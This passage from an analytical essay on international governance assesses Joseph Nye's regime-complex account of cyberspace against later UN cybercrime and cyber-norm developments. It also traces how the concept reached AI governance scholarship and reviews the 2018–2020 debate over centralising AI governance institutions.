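Signing has so far committed governments to little. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories in early December 2026. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified, and all three rejected the clause letting the International Court of Justice settle disputes. Qatar also exempted itself from the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, because it considered those articles contrary to Islamic law and its own social values. Governments had seemed more likely to agree on protecting children than on any other part of cybercrime.

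Nye treated crime and content control as separate issues, but the dispute over content has now entered the negotiations on crime. Some governments are proposing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention before the convention has taken effect. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, with a catch-all clause for other seriously harmful acts committed through computer systems. China wants states to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and Britain wants proof that neither the convention nor any other treaty already covers the conduct.

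States also failed in January 2026 to agree on how campaign groups may take part in the convention's meetings. According to Anjum and Abdalla, they still disagreed in November about how long accreditation should last and whether groups may criticise a particular country. Nye was right about which issue would attract a treaty, but he did not foresee a second treaty on it, or that the second would give governments a new place to argue about censorship.

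### Voluntary rules for war

On war, governments have taken the informal route that Nye expected rather than negotiating arms control. In June 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under these norms, a state should not:

- intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, in breach of international law
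- harm another country's computer emergency response teams
- knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts

The experts also proposed a directory of officials whom governments could contact in a serious incident.

The next expert group ended in 2017 without a report, after its members disagreed over how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival processes. Russia sponsored a working group open to all UN members, and the United States sponsored another small expert group. The two could easily have produced incompatible rules, but both finished in 2021 with consensus reports that built on the same eleven norms.

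A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025. States adopted its *Final report of the open-ended working group* (United Nations, 2025) on 11 July. The report reaffirmed the norms and provided for a single permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls this the first permanent UN mechanism on the subject. It held its first substantive session in July 2026 and takes every decision by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, so any one government can block a decision. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) welcomed the agreement as a major achievement but asked what states had given up to reach it. At the July session, several delegations complained that other governments had objected to accrediting outside organisations,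 according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

The contact directory was once only a proposal, but governments now practise using it, as diplomats did in simulation exercises in March 2025. The same eleven norms were in place in 2025 as in 2015, and they were still voluntary. Support for them grew from 20 governments to the whole UN membership, which increased what Nye called breadth but not their commitment depth, meaning the strictness of the obligations.

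This part of the record gives little support to Nye's claim that regime complexes are flexible. At the July 2026 session, delegates named AI, quantum computing and commercial hacking tools among their main worries, but the list of norms was still the one experts had written eleven years earlier. A defender could reply that the norms are general enough to cover new tools, since an attack on a hospital breaks them whether or not AI helped plan it.

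### Did like-minded groups go first?

Nye's forecast that like-minded states would act first and bring in others later has the weakest record of the five. The Budapest convention fits it well, since a European organisation drafted it and states in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific later joined. But the treaty opened for signature in 2001 and was already spreading when Nye wrote, so its growth continued a trend he could see.

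The norms on war also began in a small group, but its members were not like-minded. The UN chose the 20 states for geographical balance, and they included Belarus, Estonia, Israel and Pakistan. The norms were probably easier for other states to accept because rivals had agreed on them at the start, so neither camp could dismiss them as the other's project. That objection had held back the Budapest convention. The UN cybercrime convention, by contrast, came about when Russia assembled a majority against the treaty Western states preferred.

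In 2022, eight years after Nye's paper, the Council on Foreign Relations' task force was still urging the United States to build a "trusted, protected internet coalition". It evidently thought the existing clubs of friendly states were not enough.

### Did states hold back?

UN documents also allow a rough before-and-after comparison of what governments did, as distinct from what they agreed. In 2015 the experts wrote that the use of digital technology in future conflicts between states was becoming more likely. In 2025 the UN's members noted that such use had already occurred in conflicts in different regions and had affected civilians. They also recorded a continuing rise in malicious activity by states and others, and expressed serious concern about the increase in attacks affecting critical infrastructure, which the best-known of the eleven norms is meant to protect.

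Delegates at the July 2026 session added that state operations were becoming harder to distinguish from those of criminal groups, and that governments were using proxies so they could deny involvement. Under the norm about territory, a government that quietly tolerates a ransomware gang can say that it did not "knowingly" allow anything.

These statements do not prove that the norms failed. The 2025 passages name no culprits and give no counts. More of the world's services run on computers than in 2015, so attacks could have risen even if some governments had become more careful. An attack that a government considered and dropped usually leaves no public trace. Still, a decline in some type of attack after 2015 would be evidence of restraint, and the UN record shows no such decline.

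In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Nye (2022) wanted the United States and its allies to reinforce the norms with other means of deterrence, and did not claim that the norms were working by themselves. He argued that deterrence works in cyberspace, though differently than with nuclear weapons. He had written little about deterrence in his 2014 paper. He still drew hope from history, writing that the record of norms in other fields should dispel the idea that "this issue and this time are different". Nuclear policy was a natural source of such comparisons for him, since he had chaired the US government's group on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1970s (Wladawsky-Berger, 2022).

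The Council on Foreign Relations' task force was less hopeful about agreement with adversaries. Its report came out six months after Nye's article and included a finding headed "A Failure to Impose Costs". The task force wrote that a free and open global internet had been "a worthy aspiration", but that the internet of 2022 called for a different policy. It recommended economic pressure, more disruptive cyber operations, and public promises to spare certain types of target, which the United States would first agree on with its allies. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick later used the fragmentation of cyberspace as a warning about AI.

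Nye predicted that fragmentation would last, so its persistence is consistent with his description. The lack of restraint is also consistent with it, because his 2014 table already rated compliance as low for war. The critics make a stronger case against his view that the arrangement was good enough to leave alone. Meyer, who supports the UN process, also concedes that technology and great-power rivalry have moved faster than the work on norms.

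### Loose coupling after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a severe test of loose coupling. The UN working group, which included Russia and the Western states, still adopted reports by consensus in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention during the war, and ICANN kept Russia's top-level domains in the root zone. These outcomes are good evidence that cooperation can survive a major war when separate institutions deal with separate issues.

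These events are weaker evidence that loose coupling was the reason some cyberspace agreements survived. Nobody can observe how a single cyberspace treaty would have fared in 2022. Some of what survived was also easy to keep, since reaffirming a voluntary norm requires almost nothing of a government and signing a treaty without ratifying it requires little more. The protocol negotiations also show that disputes can spread from one institution to another, since governments brought their quarrel over content into the treaty on crime.

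Differences within cyberspace suggest another explanation, the interests of governments. Domain names and the rules on war belong to the same loosely coupled complex, yet domain names have a working hierarchy that almost everyone obeys, while the rules on war are a list of voluntary norms that states may be ignoring. The loose links between issues cannot explain that contrast, because they are common to both. Interests can explain it, because almost every government loses if the name system breaks, while many expect to gain from being able to attack or spy. Keohane and Victor had put the distribution of interests first among their explanations for climate institutions, and the cyber record after 2014 supports that part of their theory more than the claim that regime complexes adapt well.

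## How did the concept reach AI governance scholarship?

Scholars of AI governance took the regime complex concept mainly from general international relations theory, which researchers had developed largely through environmental cases. Nye's paper on cyberspace had a small influence. Five works from 2020 to 2026 apply the concept to AI. The two that cite Nye use cyberspace as an example of what goes wrong when nobody is in charge.

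Counting citations would not show how much an earlier work influenced a later paper, because authors cite for different reasons. They may take a definition from the earlier work, borrow its way of analysing a subject, or mention it as one case among several. A rough way to tell these uses apart is to imagine the paper without the citation. The earlier work mattered a great deal if the paper would lose its key term or a step in its argument, but little if it would lose only one illustration out of a dozen.

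### The 2020 conference paper

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether AI needs a single international organisation. They worked at research centres in Oxford, Copenhagen and Cambridge, and their paper was part of a conference on AI and ethics in New York that February.

They took their main terms from existing scholarship. "Regime" comes from Krasner. For "regime complex" they used the 2013 definition by Orsini, Morin and Young, which requires at least three regimes. "Fragmentation" comes from a 2009 article by Frank Biermann, Philipp Pattberg, Harro van Asselt and Fariborz Zelli in the journal *Global Environmental Politics*. It means a patchwork of institutions that work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Biermann and his co-authors used climate governance as their example and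 separated cases where the institutions support one another from cases where they conflict. This distinction suited a paper meant to weigh fragmentation without assuming it was bad.

Cihon and colleagues used the definition from Orsini and her co-authors, who had dropped the requirement that a regime complex lack a hierarchy. They could therefore write about designing "a centralised regime complex for AI", a phrase that makes little sense under the other definitions. For Raustiala and Victor, a regime complex ends if one body gains authority over all the others. On the scale that Nye borrowed from Keohane and Victor, a fully centralised regime complex would no longer be a regime complex. If Cihon and colleagues had started from Nye, they would probably have had to phrase their question differently.

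Cihon and colleagues cite Nye once, in a passage on political power, where they argue that regime complexes have suffered from the lack of a central authority. Their main example is hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to use them because they spare the ozone layer, but they also warm the climate, and governments took decades to resolve the contradiction. Cihon and colleagues then turn to the internet as a similar case. They call its regime complex "diffuse" and cite Nye for the fact that technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare each have their own venues and norms. They then cite a 2007 article by Milton Mueller and two co-authors to support the point that the UN's Internet Governance Forum has no mandate even to consolidate principles.

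Nye's work supplies only part of one example in the paper, which uses his case for a purpose he might have disputed. He had described the same spread of venues, but he thought the loose links between them allowed flexibility and that a single overarching regime was unlikely.

Most of their other evidence comes from the environment and trade, with some from health, labour and arms control. They discuss the Kyoto Protocol, which took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force, as well as the Paris Agreement and the hundreds of environmental treaties that sometimes overlap. To present the case for many institutions, they rely on a 2010 article by Elinor Ostrom about global environmental change.

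Cihon and colleagues use the word "depth" differently from Nye. They describe a dilemma between "breadth" and "depth", where depth means the strictness of the obligations. Nye had rated cyber issues on two dimensions with the same names, but by depth he meant coherence. The shared terms are therefore not evidence that Cihon and colleagues borrowed his framework.

The paper cites its authors' earlier work, which helps to explain where its examples came from. Kemp had published an article on protecting the Paris Agreement against American withdrawal or non-participation. Maas had written about military AI, and Cihon about technical standards.

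Cihon and colleagues based their account of the state of AI governance partly on *Artificial Intelligence and Robotization* (2019), a survey of the international law on those technologies by Martina Kunz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that much of the rule-making took place in forums devoted to a single domain, and that many of these forums coordinated with one another inside and outside the UN. This comes close to describing a regime complex in plainer words. Cihon and colleagues cite the survey for the "loose coordination" among AI initiatives and add the theoretical label. Ó hÉigeartaigh had joined Cihon and both co-authors in a 2019 submission to a UN panel, and the three thank Kunz for comments on their paper.

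Later in 2020 Cihon, Maas and Kemp published a journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*. In the conference paper's abstract, they had said only that they drew on the history of "other international regimes". In the new abstract they named environment, trade and security, but did not mention the internet. The journal version had more influence on later scholars, several of whom cite it by name.

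### How the label spread

Maas developed the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted to the University of Copenhagen in September 2020. Maas credits "regime complexity" to global governance studies and combines it with ideas from international law and research on how technology disrupts regulation. Maas's later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), follows the development of what its abstract calls the global AI regime complex. The abstract lists technology law, global governance scholarship and history as the book's sources. Cyberspace scholarship could fall under the last two, but neither the abstract nor Maas's summary of the thesis names it.

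Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) brought the concept to a wider audience of political scientists in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They set out a research agenda and call Maas's thesis a pioneering effort. They quote Alter and Meunier's description of a regime complex as a "larger web of international rules and regimes", and cite Keohane and Victor alongside it. They draw on Raustiala and Victor's article on plant genes for a list of things to look for in AI: old rules that shape new ones, actors who steer an issue towards a favourable venue, and contradictions between rules negotiated in parallel.

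They do not include Nye in their references. They name the internet, along with the environment and genetic resources, as an example of decentralised governance, but their source for that sentence is the article on plant genes.

Tallberg and colleagues also propose to explain AI governance through power, interests and ideas. Nye had discussed the future of cyberspace through realism, liberal institutionalism and constructivism, which emphasise the same three things. But these are the standard theories of the discipline, and Tallberg and colleagues take them from a 2012 handbook chapter, so the similarity has a simpler explanation than Nye's influence.

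The concept was still unusual in policy debate a year later. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, wrote that "few analysts" had explicitly framed the coming arrangements for AI as a regime complex. That was accurate, but Tallberg and colleagues had already done so. Klein and Patrick's notes cite Tallberg and colleagues' article for the expectation that overlapping institutions would emerge, but don't mention that it used the term "regime complex" for the result.

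Klein and Patrick take their definition of a regime complex, and much of their account of its disadvantages, from Alter and Raustiala. They use Morse and Keohane's work on contested multilateralism to describe the danger that dissatisfied states will create rival bodies. They cite Nye in only one note, as the source for cyberspace, alongside Keohane and Victor for climate. The note supports a sentence that names climate change, global health and cyberspace as fields with similar arrangements. Klein and Patrick then set cyberspace apart, calling it more of a "cautionary tale" about how discord among major powers can produce extreme fragmentation.

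Klein and Patrick cite Nye for the existence of a cyber regime complex, but disagree with him about how well it works. Nye had placed cyberspace in the middle of the scale, well short of extreme fragmentation, and had found a coherent regime for domain names at its centre. Klein and Patrick's verdict fits the rules on war and content control much better than it fits domain names, which nearly every government still shares.

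The internet matters more to them than that one note suggests. They begin by contrasting three approaches to digital governance, taken mainly from Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*: the United States leaves much to the market, the European Union emphasises rights, and China emphasises state control. They cite increasingly contentious elections for the leadership of the ITU as a sign of this conflict, and expect similar divisions over AI. Much of their view of the politics comes from the internet, though their theory of regime complexes does not.

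Roberts, Hine and colleagues draw most heavily on climate research in *Global AI governance* (2024). They describe the institutions for AI as a "weak" regime complex because some are linked but most work separately. They do not cite a definition of the term. They cite an article by Keohane and Victor for the claim that countries can cooperate in one forum while talks stall in another. Nye had relied on the same article when he made a similar argument about cyberspace. Roberts and colleagues also use work by Kenneth Abbott and Martin Jänicke on how attention in climate governance moved from one central agreement to action by many governments, cities and companies after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009.

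None of the 58 notes in Roberts and colleagues' paper refers to Nye, but one concerns cyberspace. The Council of Europe was then drafting a convention on AI, and they warned that countries left out of the drafting might refuse to join and instead press for a UN process. As evidence, they cited a 2012 article by Jonathan Clough on the Council's earlier convention on cybercrime. A lesson from cyberspace thus reached AI scholarship through a legal study of one treaty.

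By 2026 the concept had spread outside political science. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, studied a body that China had proposed in 2025. The five authors, four of whom work in industrial engineering departments, credit Raustiala and Victor with introducing the regime complex, which they call "now the standard way of describing AI governance". They draw on Morse and Keohane to interpret China's proposal but do not cite Nye. They score institutions on breadth of membership, but they trace that dimension to research on the design of international institutions.

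The concept also appears in reference works. Geith (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 research agenda, reviews the literature on AI governance together with regime complex theory in a chapter for a handbook on the subject.

The table sorts the citations in the five works by the job they do.

| Work | Source of the definition | Main sources of the analysis | Use of Nye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cihon and colleagues | Orsini, Morin and Young | Biermann and co-authors; histories of environmental and trade institutions | One example |
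| Tallberg and colleagues | Alter and Meunier; Keohane and Victor | Raustiala and Victor; general theories of international relations | None |
| Klein and Patrick | Alter and Raustiala | Alter and Raustiala; Morse and Keohane | One example |
| Roberts and colleagues | None cited | Keohane and Victor; Abbott; Jänicke | None |
| Guey and colleagues | Raustiala and Victor | Morse and Keohane; research on institutional design | None |

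### Other routes from internet research

Ideas from internet governance also reached AI governance by routes other than Nye's paper. In 2017 Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida published *A Layered Model for AI Governance* in *IEEE Internet Computing*. Both came from internet governance, Gasser as head of a Harvard research centre on the internet and Almeida as chair of the 2014 NETmundial conference in Brazil. Their model divides AI governance into a technical layer, an ethical layer, and a social and legal layer. Engineers have long described the internet in layers too, and Nye divided cyberspace into a physical layer and an informational one.

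The layered model was plausibly borrowed from internet research, but it is a different idea from the regime complex. Layers sort rules by the kind of problem they address, while the regime complex concept describes how institutions relate to each other, especially whether any of them outranks the rest. Later scholars did not treat the article on the layered model as a source for the concept. Cihon and colleagues cite it only in a list of research on national and local AI governance.

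In a later chapter, *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser describes AI governance as polycentric and credits the idea to Ostrom. He uses examples from the internet to show how new technology can lead to new kinds of governance. ICANN was a new institution, online dispute resolution a new process, and the "right to be forgotten" a new right. However, he finds that proposals for AI institutions often draw on the fields of climate, finance and nuclear energy.

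The legal scholar Scott Shackelford had applied Ostrom's ideas to cyber attacks before Nye wrote. His *Toward Cyber Peace* (2013) used ICANN, the IETF and the ITU as case studies and contrasted this bottom-up approach with the increasingly state-centred one in forums such as the ITU.

The history of polycentric governance therefore resembles that of the regime complex. Shackelford took the idea from Ostrom and applied it to cyberspace. Cihon and colleagues, and later Gasser, applied it to AI and cited Ostrom directly. Shackelford's work shows that the idea was available to internet scholars, but scholars writing about AI could draw on Ostrom without it.

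All five works in the table treat AI as a subject with its own regime complex. The political scientist Choucri (2024), in *Power and governance in the age of AI*, starts from the premise that AI is interconnected with the internet, which she calls the core of cyberspace. If AI is instead treated as part of cyberspace, nobody had to transfer the concept, and AI bodies would be further entries on Nye's map. The ITU is already on that map, and Cihon and colleagues also list it among the organisations working on AI.

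### What Nye wrote about AI

Nye also wrote about AI, but he drew his lessons from nuclear weapons. In a November opinion piece, Nye (2021) said that AI's risks were best addressed early. He co-chaired the Aspen Strategy Group, a gathering of former officials, academics, business people and journalists, and returned to the subject after its 2024 summer meeting on AI and national security.

Nye (2024) reported on that meeting in a newspaper column, *Artificial intelligence and national security*, which also ran in Arab News as *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*. He recalled that countries had agreed on a nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968, that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and that in 1978 the leading nuclear exporters agreed, despite the Cold War, to restrain sales of their most sensitive technology. He thought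 this history suggested "some paths for AI", though he noted obvious differences between the two technologies.

A treaty, an inspectorate and an agreement among exporters could together form part of a regime complex, but Nye did not describe them that way or propose the institutions of cyberspace as a model. He mentioned cyber attacks as a topic of earlier Aspen meetings, and cybersecurity as something AI could strengthen or weaken. He did not say whether AI should have one central body, and his main conclusion was that governments had to move faster.

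Nye's column was too short to discuss regime theory, so the omission is weak evidence of whether he thought the concept suited AI. The nuclear comparison does continue his earlier work. In 2014 he used nuclear history to judge how far governments had learned to manage cyberspace, and ten years later he used it again for AI.

### Source or fellow borrower?

AI scholars may have taken the regime complex concept from Nye, who brought it to digital technology, or they and Nye may have borrowed it separately from research on the environment.

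The first account is possible, because Nye published six years before Cihon, Maas and Kemp, and they knew his paper. His influence could also have reached later authors through them, since three of the other four works cite the journal version of their article. But none of the three cites it for anything about the internet. Roberts and colleagues, for example, cite it on the brittleness of central institutions and on how hard it is for poorly funded campaign groups to attend many forums. Tallberg and colleagues cite it for the view that AI governance is decentralised.

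Influence can also go uncited. Scholars usually credit whoever introduced an idea, even if they learned it from someone else, so Guey and colleagues may have learned of the regime complex from papers on AI before they cited the 2004 article on plant genes. Reference lists rarely reflect conversations and teaching. Gasser describes AI governance as a set of "principles, norms, rules, standards, and decision-making procedures", which is nearly Krasner's definition of a regime, but he gives no source. People who moved from internet governance into AI could likewise have brought Nye's outlook with them without citing him.

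Citations can also exaggerate influence. Cihon and colleagues, like Klein and Patrick, cite Nye's paper for little more than its basic description of cyberspace. Neither citation depends on his four dimensions, his ratings of seven issues or his argument against a single treaty.

The evidence for separate borrowing is stronger because it concerns essential parts of the authors' argument. Every definition they cite comes from a source other than Nye. Tallberg and colleagues, Klein and Patrick, and Roberts and colleagues all cite Keohane and Victor's 2011 article on climate change, from which Nye took his scale, and two of these three papers do not cite Nye.

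The concept that AI governance scholars borrowed was broader than environmental research. Raustiala and Victor's case was as much about patents and trade as about conservation. Orsini, Morin and Young offered a general definition, and Morse and Keohane's theory covers any field in which states challenge existing institutions. In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues called regime complexity "a mainstream approach in global governance scholarship". By then, a political scientist who noticed a dozen organisations making rules for AI would have known the term from the discipline itself, even without having read about climate change or cyberspace.

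## Should AI governance be centralised? The case made in 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, scholars and governments proposed several new international bodies for AI. The proposals differed mainly in how much authority the new body would have over existing institutions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared one central institution with many separate ones, using the history of other policy areas, and found that neither is better in general. They thought a good central body could help, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. For the time being, they wanted someone to monitor how existing institutions were developing.

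### The first proposals

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, called for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They feared that each country would write its own AI rules, that these rules would clash across borders, and that governments would then find it politically difficult to withdraw them.

Their organisation would start as an informal body, which issues guidelines and standards, rather than a formal one, which works through binding treaties. They compared the two types on six points, such as cost, flexibility and control of information, and recommended an informal start on all six, because nobody yet knew what problems AI would raise and states would be reluctant to give up authority over matters of national security. They thought AI would probably need a formal body eventually, because violations would be hard to detect and governments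 would be tempted to cheat. They pointed to world trade as a precedent, where the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 gradually turned into the WTO.

Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, proposed a "governance coordinating committee" instead of a regulator. It would track every significant AI initiative, point out gaps and overlaps, warn of new problems and bring the parties together. They compared the committee to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument. They had first suggested such committees for new technologies in 2015, in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. By 2018 they wanted a global committee with national and regional partners. The T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, later proposed that the G20 set up a committee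 of this kind.

The committee would favour voluntary standards, which Wallach and Marchant thought regulators, courts and insurers could enforce indirectly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their public promises. Courts can use an industry standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and insurers can make compliance a condition of cover. These methods work on companies but would do little to restrain an army. Wallach and Marchant accepted that only an international decision could settle whether to restrict autonomous weapons.

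Cihon, Maas and Kemp had themselves favoured a central regime in 2019. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues advised a UN panel led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. Their paper, *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, recommended a "dedicated, legitimate and well-resourced regime" under the UN. This regime could include a coordinator for existing rules, an intergovernmental panel to forecast the progress of AI, and a publicly funded laboratory to build AI for the common good. The panel's own report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), set out three possible architectures for digital cooperation as a whole.

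Canada and France, meanwhile, were trying to set up a body with hardly any authority. In June 2018 they announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, according to *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020). Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports at its members' request, look for gaps and help governments coordinate. By May 2019, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, Britain, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (Government of Canada, 2019). The founders planned to launch the panel at that summer's G7 summit in Biarritz.

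The United States refused to take part because it considered the plan too restrictive, according to Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence*. Negotiations moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the panel became the Global Partnership on AI. The United States joined in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's misuse of technology, according to WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). The partnership began with 15 members after two years of work, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

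### Power and cost

Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a subject. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while environmental policy is much less so. A central AI body could be limited to the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons, or to an input such as computing power. Some researchers object that no single body could sensibly regulate AI, because it is a collection of different technologies with different risks. Cihon and colleagues reply that many countries have an environment ministry even though the environment has no precise boundaries.

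The papers from 2018 to 2020 weigh centralisation without specifying how a central institution would be designed. Specific proposals came later, and *International AI Institutions*, a review of that literature, sorts them into seven models.

Of the six considerations Cihon and colleagues discuss, two favour centralisation, two count against it and two depend on the design. The first in favour is political power, since an institution that holds all the authority over a subject has more influence on governments and other institutions than several smaller ones would. The main example is the WTO's "chilling effect", in which negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Cihon and colleagues expect that an AI body with similar authority could study where the technology was heading and get policies changed in time.

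The WTO example shows that a central institution can be powerful, but the WTO's power held back environmental treaties. An equally powerful AI body might discourage negotiators from writing strong rules on labour or human rights. It is also unclear whether the WTO's power came from centralisation. Cihon and colleagues concede later in the paper that the WTO had the express support of the United States and may have "simply manifested state power in institutional form". Keohane had likewise attributed the unity of the trade system to the gains that nearly every member made from it. If these explanations are right, a central AI body would not become powerful just by copying the WTO's structure.

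Cihon and colleagues also cite research that links uncertainty about technology and preferences to somewhat more centralisation. Keohane and Victor drew the opposite lesson from climate change, where uncertainty pushed governments away from a single treaty. Both can be right if they apply to different tasks. A government that cannot tell how fast AI will advance may want one trusted body to collect the evidence, and for the same reason may refuse to be bound by that body's rules. Uncertainty would be a reason to create something like the Canadian-French panel, but not an AI equivalent of the WTO.

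The second argument for centralisation is cost. Every institution needs a secretariat, holds meetings and asks for reports. Lawyers speak of "treaty congestion" in environmental policy, where governments have to keep up with hundreds of agreements and poorer countries struggle to take part. In AI, Cihon and colleagues already saw campaign groups facing the expense of attending simultaneous meetings around the world, and organisations competing for the same few machine learning experts. Companies can afford to attend, and may end up shaping the rules if their critics can't.

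This argument is more convincing than the one about power because it relies less on a single case. It is less clear how much a central body would save. No treaty dealt specifically with AI in 2020, let alone hundreds. Even a single organisation responsible for weapons, cars and medical devices would presumably need a committee for each, and a small delegation would still have to choose which to attend.

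### Slow to build and hard to change

Negotiating a central institution can take so long that the technology changes first, and companies or states may set their own rules in the meantime. Cihon and colleagues discuss the Kyoto Protocol and compare two rounds of trade talks.

| | First GATT talks (1947) | Uruguay Round (from 1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 countries | 125 parties |
| Length | 8 months | 91 months |
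| Tariff cut | 26% | 38% |

The later round had between six and seven times as many participants and took more than eleven times as long. But both rounds belong to the same trade system, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of centralisation. It is better evidence that talks slow down as more countries join and more is at stake. The tariff figures also understate what the later round achieved. Although it was the slowest negotiation in the paper, it produced the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property and the WTO, which Cihon and colleagues use to show what centralisation can do.

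They also give a more specific reason to expect delay. Agreement on a new technology tends to be hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when some states or companies know far more about it than others. Both conditions hold for AI. These conditions would also slow down a small group that included the leading countries, and a group without those countries would have little control over the technology.

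The Canadian-French panel offers little support for Cihon and colleagues' suggestion that informal groups of like-minded states can act faster. The panel could not bind anyone, and its founders first brought it to the G7, yet it took three times as long to launch as the 1947 tariff talks.

A central institution may also be brittle once it exists, because the features that make it stable can stop it from adapting. The International Labour Organization (ILO), for example, had great difficulty in the 1990s reforming who takes part and how it makes rules. This example is awkward for Kemp, who with colleagues had recommended the ILO's system of representation, in which employers and workers vote alongside governments, as an innovative model for AI a year earlier.

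They also changed how they used another precedent. In 2019 they cited the UN Environment Programme as a successful coordinator of environmental agreements. In 2020 they noted that those agreements did not have to defer to it when they overlapped, and that turf wars and contradictory policies had followed. The two judgements are compatible, but the second points to a risk for Wallach and Marchant's proposed committee, which would have no authority over the institutions it coordinated.

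Brittleness includes the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the institution meant to control them. With a single institution, lobbyists have only one target. Cihon and colleagues point to the World Health Organization, whose critics alleged undue corporate influence on its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. One disputed case is not enough evidence that central bodies are easier to capture. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that having many institutions can help the powerful, who can afford to send representatives to every meeting.

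They also argue that having many institutions is safer because all of them would have to fail at once for the arrangement to fail. This would be true if the institutions could replace one another. But if UN talks on autonomous weapons collapsed, the ITU could not take over, so the subject would have no forum. Several institutions can also fail together if they all depend on the same government.

Cihon and colleagues list remedies for brittleness, including regular renegotiation, sunset clauses that end a rule on a set date, and adding new parts to an institution over time. They conclude that brittleness depends far more on design than on centralisation. Their summary table lists brittleness as a point against centralisation, although by their own reasoning it belongs with the considerations that depend on design.

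### Breadth against commitment depth

The other argument against centralisation is that treaties that demand a lot of their members rarely attract many. Governments negotiating the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with strong obligations, so they settled for pledges and reviews with few legal duties, which the president could accept without the Senate. This weakened the agreement for every country, and the United States later announced that it would leave anyway.

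The Paris Agreement is only one case, but it resembles AI more closely than most of the paper's examples do. The countries that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist global rules, and an ambitious AI treaty would face the same obstacle in the US Senate.

Separate agreements might avoid the problem. By some accounts, the Asia Pacific Partnership helped climate policy because it won voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal for separate treaties on autonomous weapons, covering testing standards, liability and limits on use. A major power could then accept at least some of them, though the obvious risk is that it would accept only the easy ones.

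The trade-off can also weaken over time. Cihon and colleagues observe that successful agreements, such as those on trade and the ozone layer, tend to gain members and become stricter. Low demands also do not guarantee wide membership. The Canadian-French panel would have imposed no binding rules, but the United States stayed out until it came to see the group as a way to counter China. American strategy explains that decision better than how much the panel required of its members.

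### Forum shopping and coordination

Cihon and colleagues think forum shopping can help or hinder governance. Rich countries first tried to move the subject of intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization, then took it to the trade talks despite developing countries' protests. From this and similar cases, Cihon and colleagues infer that success at forum shopping depends on power, and that the United States has led most of the successful attempts.

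They suggest that a well-designed central body could deter forum shopping. The intellectual property case is weak support for that, because the rich countries moved the issue to the most centralised institution available, and did so because it was powerful. A strong AI body might attract forum shoppers in the same way, with governments trying to bring in any issue on which they expected to win.

Landmines are the example of forum shopping that helped. Campaigners and sympathetic governments were frustrated with talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so they negotiated a ban, the Ottawa Treaty, outside it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same because talks on those weapons under the convention have been slow. The landmine precedent is encouraging if the goal is a ban that covers most of the world, but the United States, Russia and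 China never joined the Ottawa Treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the states most able to build them.

Companies can forum shop too. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but seemed to give UN meetings lower priority.

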